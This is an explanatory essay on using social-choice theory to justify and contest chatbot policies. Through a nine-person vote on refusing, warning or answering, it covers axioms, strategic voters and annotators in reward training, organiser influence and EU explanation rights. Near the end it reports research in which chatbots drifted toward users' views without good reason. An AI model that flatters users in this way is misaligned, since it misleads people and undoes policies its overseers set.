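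Abramowitz and Mattei call a deception material if the truth would change whether the decision meets the person's demand. Suppose a group uses Borda scores only when there is no Condorcet winner, but says that it applied the Borda rule. This deception is immaterial to someone who only cares which option won, but not to someone who insists on the Borda rule for every possible set of rankings. Even if the Borda winner won, the claim misleads that person, because with slightly different rankings the group would have ignored the scores.

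An honest developer can avoid the problem by stating the rule the system follows separately from the principles that support the outcome. Anyone with access to the system can then test whether it follows that rule.

### The Decision-Evaluation Paradox

A group can also misdescribe its own decisions without meaning to. Abramowitz and Mattei show that a group can use an axiom to choose every outcome and still never make a decision that obeys it. They call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Their example has two profiles, two outcomes and the four possible rules. If the outcomes are refusing and answering, it looks like this:

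| Rule | Outcome in profile 1 | Outcome in profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Refuse | Refuse |
| f₂ | Refuse | Answer |
| f₃ | Answer | Refuse |
| f₄ | Answer | Answer |

Suppose an axiom accepts only two decisions, refusing in profile 1 under rule f₁ and answering in profile 2 under rule f₄. It allows exactly one outcome in each profile, so a developer can act on it by refusing in profile 1 and answering in profile 2. But a system that does this is following f₂, and the axiom accepts no decision made under f₂.

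People sometimes make demands like this axiom, though it looks contrived because it depends on both the rule and the profile. In one of Abramowitz and Mattei's examples, a researcher wants a conference to choose its best paper by the Borda rule, unless the researcher's own paper would lose under Borda and win under plurality. The paradox cannot arise if an axiom that settles every profile concerns only the rule, or only the profile and the outcome.

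A justification can mislead in practice when a group combines several axioms, as in Schmidtlein's procedure, which goes down a ranked list of axioms and applies the first one that settles the profile. Suppose the first axiom requires outcome X in profile 1 and either X or Y in profile 2. The second requires Y or Z in profile 1 and Z in profile 2. The group chooses X in profile 1, because the first axiom settles it, and Z in profile 2, because only the second axiom does. It can cite an axiom for each decision, yet its overall rule violates both axioms, the first in profile 2 and the second in profile 1. The group should therefore say that it follows the list, not that its rule satisfies the listed axioms.

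### Networks that get the winners right and break the axioms

When the system is a neural network, even its developer may not know which rule it follows. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) trained three types of small network to imitate the plurality, Borda and Copeland voting rules. They used computer-generated profiles with up to 77 voters and seven options, each labelled with the correct winners. They then measured how often the networks picked exactly the right winners and how often the networks satisfied the axioms.

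One network trained on plurality got the winners right in 95.4% of profiles but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5%. In the other 19.5%, renaming the options changed which one won, which never happens under plurality itself. Two of the three types of network also often violated anonymity, so the result could depend on the order of the voters. The third type is anonymous by design because it averages over the voters. All the networks always satisfied the Pareto principle.

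The two figures differ partly because one test was stricter. Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out that accuracy requires one correct answer per profile, whereas the neutrality test used 50 random renamings of each profile and counted a single slip as a violation. This difference in strictness doesn't help a developer justify a particular outcome, though. Such a network might pick refusal for the nine people, as plurality would. The argument from tops-only, anonymity, neutrality and the other axioms would be valid for that outcome, but the same network might have picked the warning if the options had appeared in a different order.

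Adding training examples with the options or voters renamed did not reliably fix this, but building the axiom into the system did. In another experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks directly on the axioms and, for each profile, averaged a network's outputs over all renamings of the options. The best of these satisfied anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle in every test, and the Condorcet principle in 96.8% of the profiles where it applied, compared with 95.5% for the Borda rule. It disagreed with the most similar known rule about 9% of the time, so a developer couldn't accurately describe it as Borda or plurality. These networks were far smaller than those behind chatbots, so the same percentages may not apply to reward models.

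### Stakeholders who misreport

Every justification starts from the reported profile, and people may have reasons to misreport their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem affects every voting rule that accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner without using chance, could elect any of three or more options, and doesn't simply follow one person. Under any such rule, there is some profile in which a voter can get a better outcome by misreporting while everyone else is honest. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) notes that the theorem doesn't establish when this will happen, or what to expect when several people could do it at once.

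Both questions come up for the nine people if the developer uses plurality:

| First choices reported | A (refuse) | B (warn) | C (answer plainly) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| The two C>B>A voters put B first | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |
| The three B>C>A voters put C first | 4 | 0 | 5 | C |
| Both groups do this | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |

All five rank refusal last, so either group gains by switching if the other votes honestly. If both switch, refusal wins. If only one C>B>A voter switches, the result is a 4–4 tie, which would be enough if the rule broke ties in favour of B. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) makes the general point that manipulating plurality voting takes either a coalition or one voter and a fixed tie-breaker.

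Misreporting isn't always harmful. When the two C>B>A voters switch, the warning wins, and a majority honestly prefers it to each alternative. The result is worse if the three B>C>A voters report C>B>A. The developer then sees four people who rank A>B>C and five who rank C>B>A. Plain answering has a majority of first choices, beats both rivals by 5 to 4, and leads on Borda points by 10 to 9 and 8. Seven of the nine people honestly prefer the warning to plain answering, but examining the axioms would not reveal the mistake, because plurality, Borda and the Condorcet principle all support plain answering.

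The Borda rule resists manipulation in this profile. The four people who want a refusal might try putting the warning last, but if three of them do so, plain answering, their worst outcome, wins. In other profiles, a single voter can manipulate the rule. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, the French Academy of Sciences tried the Borda rule and gave it up for this reason.

### Strategic annotators

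Annotators who train a reward model can misreport too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two annotators and two answers. The answers have two features, called helpfulness and caution here. One annotator values only helpfulness and the other only caution. The first answer scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0 on caution.

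If both annotators are honest, the first answer has a total value of 1 and the second 0.75, so a system that maximises the total picks the first. If the annotator who values helpfulness pretends to dislike caution as much as the other likes it, caution cancels out. The totals become 0.5 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second, so the system picks the second. The manipulator gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad.

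A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Requiring this can greatly reduce the benefit a method provides. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, there are cases in which any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or about 11% for nine annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator, whose wishes may be the opposite of everyone else's, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be nearly worthless.

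One proposed compromise is to estimate how much each annotator values each feature and take the median for every feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, because someone who is already above it can't raise it by going higher. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons, and if the number of annotators also grows, the result approaches the best one. This guarantee holds only if the available policies can combine the features freely, so it would not apply if more helpfulness always meant less caution.

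*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies a simpler form of manipulation. In the usual model of annotators, someone who slightly prefers an answer picks it only slightly more than half the time. An annotator can therefore gain influence over the trained model by always picking that answer, which makes the preference appear stronger than it is. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training is strategyproof if all annotators already choose with complete consistency, because they then cannot exaggerate their preferences any further.

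In that case, a model trained with every annotator having the same influence on every question has the same average effect as a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and does what that person wants. For the nine people, a random dictatorship would refuse 44% of the time, warn 33% of the time and answer plainly 22% of the time. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's report matters only when the system draws that person, and an honest report then gets them their favourite answer. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that don't involve chance.

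The proof of this result assumes that the deployed model keeps choosing answers with the probabilities it learned. It doesn't cover a developer who pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer, which would be the Borda winner. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that reward training behaves like a Borda vote, in which people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Random dictatorship can also sacrifice a lot of welfare. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, it mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case. In their tests on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because this pattern of preferences didn't arise. This is encouraging evidence about how much welfare is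 lost to strategyproofness, but the data don't show how people behave when they are trying to manipulate a model.

Developers could also pay annotators to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments would also suit hired annotators better than members of the public voting on a constitution.

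### Whether explanations make misreporting easier

An explanation shows people how the system turns their reported preferences into decisions, and a manipulator needs the same information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that annotators are strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it on annotators.

Theory supports the narrower claim that knowing about other people's votes creates opportunities for manipulation. Researchers ask whether, given what a voter knows, some false ranking would never give that voter a worse result than the true ranking and would sometimes give a better one. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) traces this approach to work by Conitzer and others in 2011. According to *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021), voters who know nothing about the other votes have no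 such false ranking under the Borda rule or under rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists.

Fairly little information may be enough to manipulate a vote. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit in which neural networks learned to manipulate elections with up to six options and 21 voters. Sufficiently large networks manipulated profitably under every rule tested, although their only information was which option beat which in one-to-one comparisons. The minimal supports that Contet and colleagues propose as explanations consist of exactly this kind of information.

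None of these results measures how many people would misreport their preferences after reading an explanation, so the rest is conjecture. Contrastive explanations seem the riskiest, because telling the two C>B>A voters that the warning would have won if they had put it first is close to telling them how to misreport. An explanation given after a vote can't change that vote, so the danger is greatest when the same people vote repeatedly on similar questions. Keeping the rule secret would be a poor defence, since insiders would still know it and only the losers would be unable to check it.

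### Organisers who shape the input

The people who run the process can change the outcome without touching anyone's ranking. The Borda rule and the Condorcet principle both support the warning for the nine people, but small changes to the input can alter that:

| Change to the input | Borda winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | Warn | Warn |
| Organisers add two reworded refusals, which everyone ranks directly behind the original | Refuse | Warn |
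| Organisers fail to recruit the two people who most want plain answers | Warn | Refuse |
| Moderators remove the warning as an option | Answer plainly | Answer plainly |

Adding near-copies of refusal helps it under the Borda rule, as it does in reward training, but doesn't change the Condorcet winner here, because the warning still beats each version of refusal by 5 to 4. Recruitment changes the Condorcet winner but not the Borda winner. Without the two missing people, refusal beats both alternatives by 4 to 3, but the warning still leads on Borda points by 10 to 8. An organiser could therefore choose between near-copies and selective recruitment to suit the axiom. If the warning is left off the ballot, plain answering beats refusal by 5 to 4, and the remaining rankings can't show that most people wanted something else.

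These influences are easy to miss in AI training. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that standard training already gives some people more influence than others because of who enters the pool of annotators. Near-copies can also arise without a dishonest organiser, and Halpern and colleagues expect them to become a larger source of variation in rewards as language models produce more fluent paraphrases of the same answer.

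The wording and order of the options also matter. "Refuse to help" and "protect the public by declining" describe the same behaviour, but people may well rank them differently. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) studies a planner who chooses the order of the options to exploit how it anchors voters' judgments. Under some voting rules, a planner who knows nothing about the voters' preferences has no safe way to do this. Better information never removes an opportunity the planner already had. This is a reason to randomise the order, or at least to fix it before anyone sees preliminary votes.

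Organisers can fairly reply that somebody has to recruit participants and remove spam. An honest organiser and a dishonest one may make the same decision, so rerunning the vote with different choices is more useful than guessing at motives. If the warning still wins after the organisers merge near-copies and give underrepresented groups more weight, complaints about those choices are much weaker. But a rerun can't test the moderators' decision to remove a statement before the vote, such as the one about reporting illegal activity in the public constitution project, because nobody voted on it.

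### Publishing the ballots

To check a justification fully, people need the rankings it starts from. Removing names may not keep those rankings private when there are many options. Three options allow only six possible rankings, so many voters share each one, but ten options allow 3,628,800, so most complete rankings in a vote among a thousand people could be unique.

When ballots are published, a unique ranking makes it possible to buy or force votes. An employer could tell a worker to put a certain option first and arrange the others in an unusual order, then look for that order among the published ballots. Votes on many short statements can also identify a person. Someone who knows how a colleague voted on a dozen Polis statements may be able to find the matching record and read the colleague's other votes, which could include views on race or religion.

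Organisers can publish less of the ranking data if their argument depends on less of it. The argument from the Condorcet principle requires only the warning's two head-to-head results, and an argument for the Borda winner requires only the margin between each pair of options. These totals reveal far less than nine complete rankings, but in small groups they can still reveal individual preferences. A 9 to 0 result, for example, would show how each person ranked that pair.

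Readers who see only totals have to trust whoever counted the votes. The organisers could let an independent auditor inspect the ballots in confidence. This would protect the voters, but the losers would still have to trust the auditor. They may accept that for a chatbot's policy on lock-picking, but if the policy is on political speech, they might suspect the auditor as well.

### Defences and their gaps

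A developer who fixes the axioms before anyone votes can't tailor them to the votes cast, but may be able to predict the result. A company with years of user data, for example, could commit to tops-only, which counts only first choices, because it predicts that refusal would lead on them. The axioms also have to determine an outcome, because a developer who commits to both tops-only and the Condorcet principle can still choose between them after the vote. Early commitment helps with misreporting too. Under Wojtowicz and colleagues' random dictatorship, people have a reason to be honest only if the designer sets each person's chance of selection without looking at the reports.

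Publishing rival justifications deals with selection more directly. For the nine people, the developer could print the arguments for refusal and for the warning side by side, and report that a search found no argument for plain answering. That report would be only as reliable as the search and its corpus. Nardi's program, for example, would miss the argument for refusal. Readers who see both arguments may also become less willing to accept the result, which would be a disadvantage for the developer but not necessarily a fault in the method.

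Recomputing the result independently catches errors in the count and false claims about the rule. An outsider with access to the system can also rename the options or reorder the voters, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou did, and see whether the outcome changes when it shouldn't. But if the three B>C>A voters misreport their preferences under plurality, every recount will still show that plain answering won. A recount also can't include people the organisers never invited.

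## What affected people would need in order to contest the outcome

To contest an outcome, a person needs evidence of a fault and a remedy that fits it. In the table below, "operator" means the organisation that runs both the vote and the AI system, such as the chatbot's developer.

| What a challenger disputes | What the operator must publish | What a successful challenge should change |
|---|---|---|
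| Who took part | How it recruited people, whom it screened out and how many joined from each group | The operator recruits the missing people or adjusts the weights, then recomputes the outcome |
| What the operator recorded | The exact questions and their order, plus private access for each person to their own record | The operator corrects the record and recomputes |
| Which options people could choose | Every proposed option, with a reason for each removal, merger or rewording | The option goes on the ballot and people vote again |
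| Which axioms the operator admitted | The full corpus, the date the operator fixed it and any rival justifications | The operator revises the corpus, and reopens the decision if it chose the axioms after seeing the votes |
| Whether a step follows | The steps in order, and a voting rule that satisfies all the axioms | The operator withdraws the argument, and the outcome stands only if another valid one supports it |
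| Whether the system follows the outcome | The decision in a testable form, the test prompts and results, and a log of changes to the model | The operator fixes the system, and the decision stands |

One wrong record can reverse a decision. Suppose one of the three people recorded as ranking B>C>A had actually reported A>B>C. After the correction, refusal (A) beats both alternatives by 5 to 4 and replaces the warning (B) as the Condorcet winner, but the warning still wins under the Borda rule, by 11 points to 10. Whether the person's complaint changes the chatbot's policy therefore depends on which axioms the operator relied on.

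An accurate record can still be open to dispute. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form and describes asking people for their preferences as an intervention that shapes the answers. In one well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. A challenger who thinks the wording was slanted could ask for a second vote with different wording. But if the two votes disagree, people may have no fixed preference that would show which one to use.

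The missing option may be not to use AI at all. Bachmann and colleagues put this choice first among the points in an AI system's development where the public could have a say. The nine people could only rank the chatbot's three possible answers, so someone who thinks that no chatbot should handle such requests couldn't express that view.

People contesting the outcome need repeated tests to check the last row of the table, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The audit of group recommendations found this variation.

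### Ranking the axioms in advance

Disputes about axioms are the hardest to settle after a vote, when everyone knows which axiom favours whom. *Voting by Axioms* offers a way to settle them beforehand. Schmidtlein and Endriss published the formal version in 2023. A set of axioms 𝒜 forces an outcome O on a profile R if at least one voting rule satisfies all of 𝒜, and

F(R) = O for every voting rule F that satisfies all of 𝒜.

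Before voting, the group ranks several such sets from best to worst. After the vote, it goes down the list to the first set that forces an outcome and adopts that outcome.

Suppose the nine people's list has two entries: the Condorcet principle alone, and the plurality set, which consists of the six axioms (including tops-only) used in the earlier argument for refusal.

- If the Condorcet principle comes first, it forces the warning, and the group never consults the plurality set.
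- If the plurality set comes first, it forces refusal, and the group never consults the Condorcet principle.

The second list would not reach the Condorcet principle for any other profile either. Any group choosing among three answers can be divided into threes, pairs and single people, as in the argument for refusal, so the plurality set always forces an outcome. The first list would use the plurality set only when there is no Condorcet winner.

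Schmidtlein and Endriss prove that a set of axioms forces an outcome on every profile if and only if exactly one voting rule satisfies it. A group can therefore guarantee a decision by putting such a set at the bottom of its list. Adding axioms to a set never reduces the number of profiles it settles, as long as some rule still satisfies them all. Schmidtlein and Endriss also show that, once someone has written out the axioms, a standard solver can find the forced outcome with at most two calls per option, or six for the chatbot.

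The procedure guarantees that decisions are consistent with some of the axioms they rely on, but not all. The guarantee holds for axioms that concern one profile at a time, such as the Pareto and Condorcet principles. It doesn't hold for anonymity, which compares profiles. Two profiles that differ only in who holds which ranking could get different outcomes if they are decided using different sets of axioms, even when both sets include anonymity. A challenger who suspects unequal treatment would therefore need to compare several decisions.

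Ranking the sets of axioms is a lot of work, since ten axioms form 1,023 non-empty sets. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest that people rank the individual axioms instead and derive the order of the sets from that ranking. One method puts smaller sets first and, among sets of equal size, compares their highest-ranked axioms. With the eight axioms discussed here, this method gives the nine people the warning even if they rank the Condorcet principle last, because that principle is the only axiom that forces an outcome on their profile by itself.

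Boixel and Endriss's method, which compares the least appealing axiom in each set, can lead to the opposite answer. If the nine people rank the Condorcet principle last and cancellation just above it, the result is refusal, because every argument for the warning relies on one of those two axioms. The same ranking can therefore lead to either answer, so the group also has to agree on the method before it votes.

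### Who ranks the axioms

People who disagree about chatbots will probably disagree about axioms too. Bachmann and colleagues say that questions about the process itself, such as how much weight each group of stakeholders should get, also need a democratic answer, perhaps from a deliberative council that experts advise. But the council needs a voting rule as well. Suppose its three members rank the Condorcet principle, the plurality set and a set of Borda axioms like this:

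| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Condorcet | Plurality | Borda |
| 2 | Plurality | Borda | Condorcet |
| 3 | Borda | Condorcet | Plurality |

The majorities form a cycle, so the council has the same problem as the voters it was meant to help. Another vote on how the council should vote could also end in a cycle.

The group doesn't have to agree on a ranking of the axioms if every ranking that anyone supports leads to the same outcome. If the outcomes differ, Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest allowing ties between sets of axioms and keeping every option that one of the top sets elects. For the nine people, a tie between the Condorcet principle and the plurality set would leave refusal and the warning, and rule out plain answering.

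The nine people could then hold a run-off between the two. With only two options, plurality and the Condorcet principle always agree, and here both favour the warning by 5 to 4. A supporter of plurality can still object that the warning wins only with the help of the two people whose first choice was a plain answer, which tops-only was supposed to prevent.

No formal method removes this last disagreement, but an operator can settle the ranking before the vote, name who approved it and set a date for reviewing it. Those who lose could then campaign to change the ranking for future decisions without reopening every past one.

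### Letting each voter choose the settings

The nine people need a common ranking because they share one chatbot policy. People don't have to agree when each can have a different result. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) uses this freedom in a design for deliberative polls, in which people read arguments before they vote. A large poll attracts more arguments than anyone will read, so something has to select which ones people see, and that selection can influence the vote.

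Their rule gives each argument a score that anyone can recompute:

score = own endorsements + α × endorsements of the arguments it reinforces + β × endorsements of the arguments it rebuts

An argument's endorsements are the voters who cited it when they voted. The voter chooses α, β and how many arguments to see. In Syed and colleagues' example, a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses. These are the arguments in favour, scored with α = 0.5 and two different values of β:

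| Argument | Endorsements | Linked argument | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded at night | 46 | None | **46** | **46** |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving | 31 | Rebuts "depot noise" (9) | **35.5** | 40 |
| The city already owns the buses | 12 | Rebuts "schools need the money" (39) | 31.5 | **51** |
| Shift workers mostly have low incomes | 4 | Reinforces "stranded at night" (46) | 27 | 27 |
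| Fewer cars means lower emissions | 3 | None | 3 | 3 |

A voter who asks for two arguments sees the ones in bold. Raising β brings in the reply to the opponents' most popular objection.

Syed and colleagues set seven conditions for a rule that ranks arguments, each with a test. The same evidence and settings must always produce the same list. A score may depend only on the argument itself and a limited, stated set of related arguments. Swapping the authors' names must not change the list, nor must replacing every text with a code. Anyone must be able to reconstruct past lists from the archive and trace each part of a score to a public record. Voters must control their own settings. A machine-learned ranking fails at least four of these conditions, and Syed and colleagues would exclude it however well it performed. Under their own rule, a dispute about a list concerns a wrong count, a wrong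 link or the choice of settings.

They also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a limited number of arguments can cover every reason on a given list. Their rule avoids this difficulty because it only adds up endorsements and doesn't search for the best coverage. Their benchmark was a method that uses the reasons attached to each argument and always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. They used it only for comparison because it fails their conditions.

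Tests of the rule used about 17,000 simulated polls. In the standard setup, with 1,000 voters and up to 20 arguments per side, the lists covered an average of 81% of the reasons people had given by the end, compared with 84% for the benchmark. Most of the remaining gap arose because early voters couldn't see reasons nobody had written yet.

When every argument was sound, the rule's lists covered about as many reasons as random lists. When a quarter of the voters flooded the poll with near-identical arguments, the rule's lists covered 37% of the reasons, compared with 44% for random lists. But the rule put varied arguments nearer the top. During the flood, its first five arguments covered about a third of the reasons, while the first five in random lists covered less than a fifth. The rule's lists also covered more reasons than random lists when many submissions gave no real reason.

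The flood did the most damage when a link counted fully no matter how few people had asserted it. That setting cut coverage to about 22%. Voters who choose it weaken their own protection, so people who control the settings also need to be told which ones are risky.

These results describe simulated voters who never change their minds. They also rest on the assumption that nobody can vote under several identities, and they don't show whether the rule disadvantages minority views. The design still shows how an operator could make one part of a vote easy to dispute. The nine people could each choose what to read with their own settings, but they would still need a shared rule for what the chatbot does.

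### An illustration: challenging one rule in a public constitution

In this invented example, a company has built a constitution from public votes on Polis, much as the Collective Constitutional AI project did. One rule tells the model to refuse to explain how to open a lock without a key. In the larger of the two opinion groups, 85% agreed with the rule, as did 86% of the 200 members of the smaller group. Its score is 0.85 × 0.86 = 0.731, just above the company's threshold of 0.72. A college that trains locksmiths has objected to the rule.

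| Step | What happens | Can existing tools do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complaint | The college says that nobody from the trade took part | Partly. Published votes help, but recruitment records have to come from the company |
| 2. Recount | The college confirms the score of 0.731 | Yes |
| 3. Ruling | A review panel of nine people agrees that the trade should have a say and invites 40 trainees to vote | No. This is a judgement about fair representation |
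| 4. New votes | All 40 join the smaller group and 20 agree with the rule. Support there falls to 80% and the score to 0.68, so the rule fails | Yes. Polis can collect the votes and regroup the voters |
| 5. Replacement | The panel ranks refusing, warning and answering plainly, and its rankings match the nine-person profile. Its agreed list puts the Condorcet principle first, so the warning wins | Yes. Programs can find the outcome and an argument for it |
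| 6. Remedy | The company rewrites the rule and retrains the model | Partly. Training doesn't guarantee that the model follows the rule |
| 7. Check | The college puts the same questions about locks to the old and new models | Partly. Tests can reveal failures but can't cover every prompt |

The third step decides the case. The trainees now make up a sixth of the smaller group, far more than their share of the population, so the company could fairly complain that the college has packed the vote. If the panel had invited four trainees and two had agreed with the rule, the score would have been 0.725 and the rule would have stood. Software can calculate both results, but the panel has to decide how many trainees to invite, and it should do so before anyone knows how they will vote.

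### Legal rights to an explanation

European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation, but these rights don't reach the vote behind a chatbot's policy. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces, the right depends on several conditions:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
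- The system is high-risk and appears in the act's Annex III, which includes uses such as recruitment. Critical infrastructure is an exception.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

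It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act. The obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a deployer could argue that the right does not cover any systems until December 2027.

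Data-protection law also focuses on individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers those in which a person takes part, as the deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains.

A chatbot's refusal to answer a question about locks would rarely meet the conditions of Article 86, and a vote on the chatbot's general policy isn't a decision about any one person. Even where the right to an explanation clearly applies, it wouldn't cover how the preferences were combined. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant with the help of a recruitment system whose developer combined many managers' preferences by the Borda rule. The applicant can ask the employer what part the system played. But the developer chose the Borda rule, and the guide notes that developers don't have to answer requests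 from affected people. Article 86 also entitles the applicant only to an explanation, not to a different decision, so it doesn't make the outcome contestable.

### Institutions instead of proofs

Critics could say that the attention to axioms is misplaced, and that people need a part in making the decision, a body that hears appeals or a choice of models. The invented case supports them to some extent, because the college won through a panel that had the power to order new votes, and the axioms mattered only later. The earlier experiment on dividing goods, in which control mattered more than explanations, also gives them some support. Bachmann and colleagues, who favour formal methods, accept that these methods can help evaluate efforts to include marginalised people but can't replace those efforts.

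A second criticism is that the vote may matter less than what happens in the conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model can reflect the public's mix of opinions overall and still tell each user what they already believe. In a small test on contested moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view, often without a good reason. If the lock-picking chatbot drops its warning whenever a user complains, the nine people's vote has achieved little. The paper therefore calls for oversight of interfaces, preference data collection and audits as well as of the model.

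These are good reasons to build the institutions first, since even a flawless proof is of little use to someone who has nowhere to send an objection. But an appeal body also needs principles, or it may decide similar cases differently without the losing parties knowing why. If it has to name the axioms behind each ruling, later challengers can check whether it applied them consistently.

Letting users choose a model works well for matters that affect only the user, such as tone or the length of answers. It doesn't suit the lock-picking dispute, because the four people who want a refusal may be worried about burglars, and a setting that stops the chatbot from explaining lock-picking to those four wouldn't help with that.
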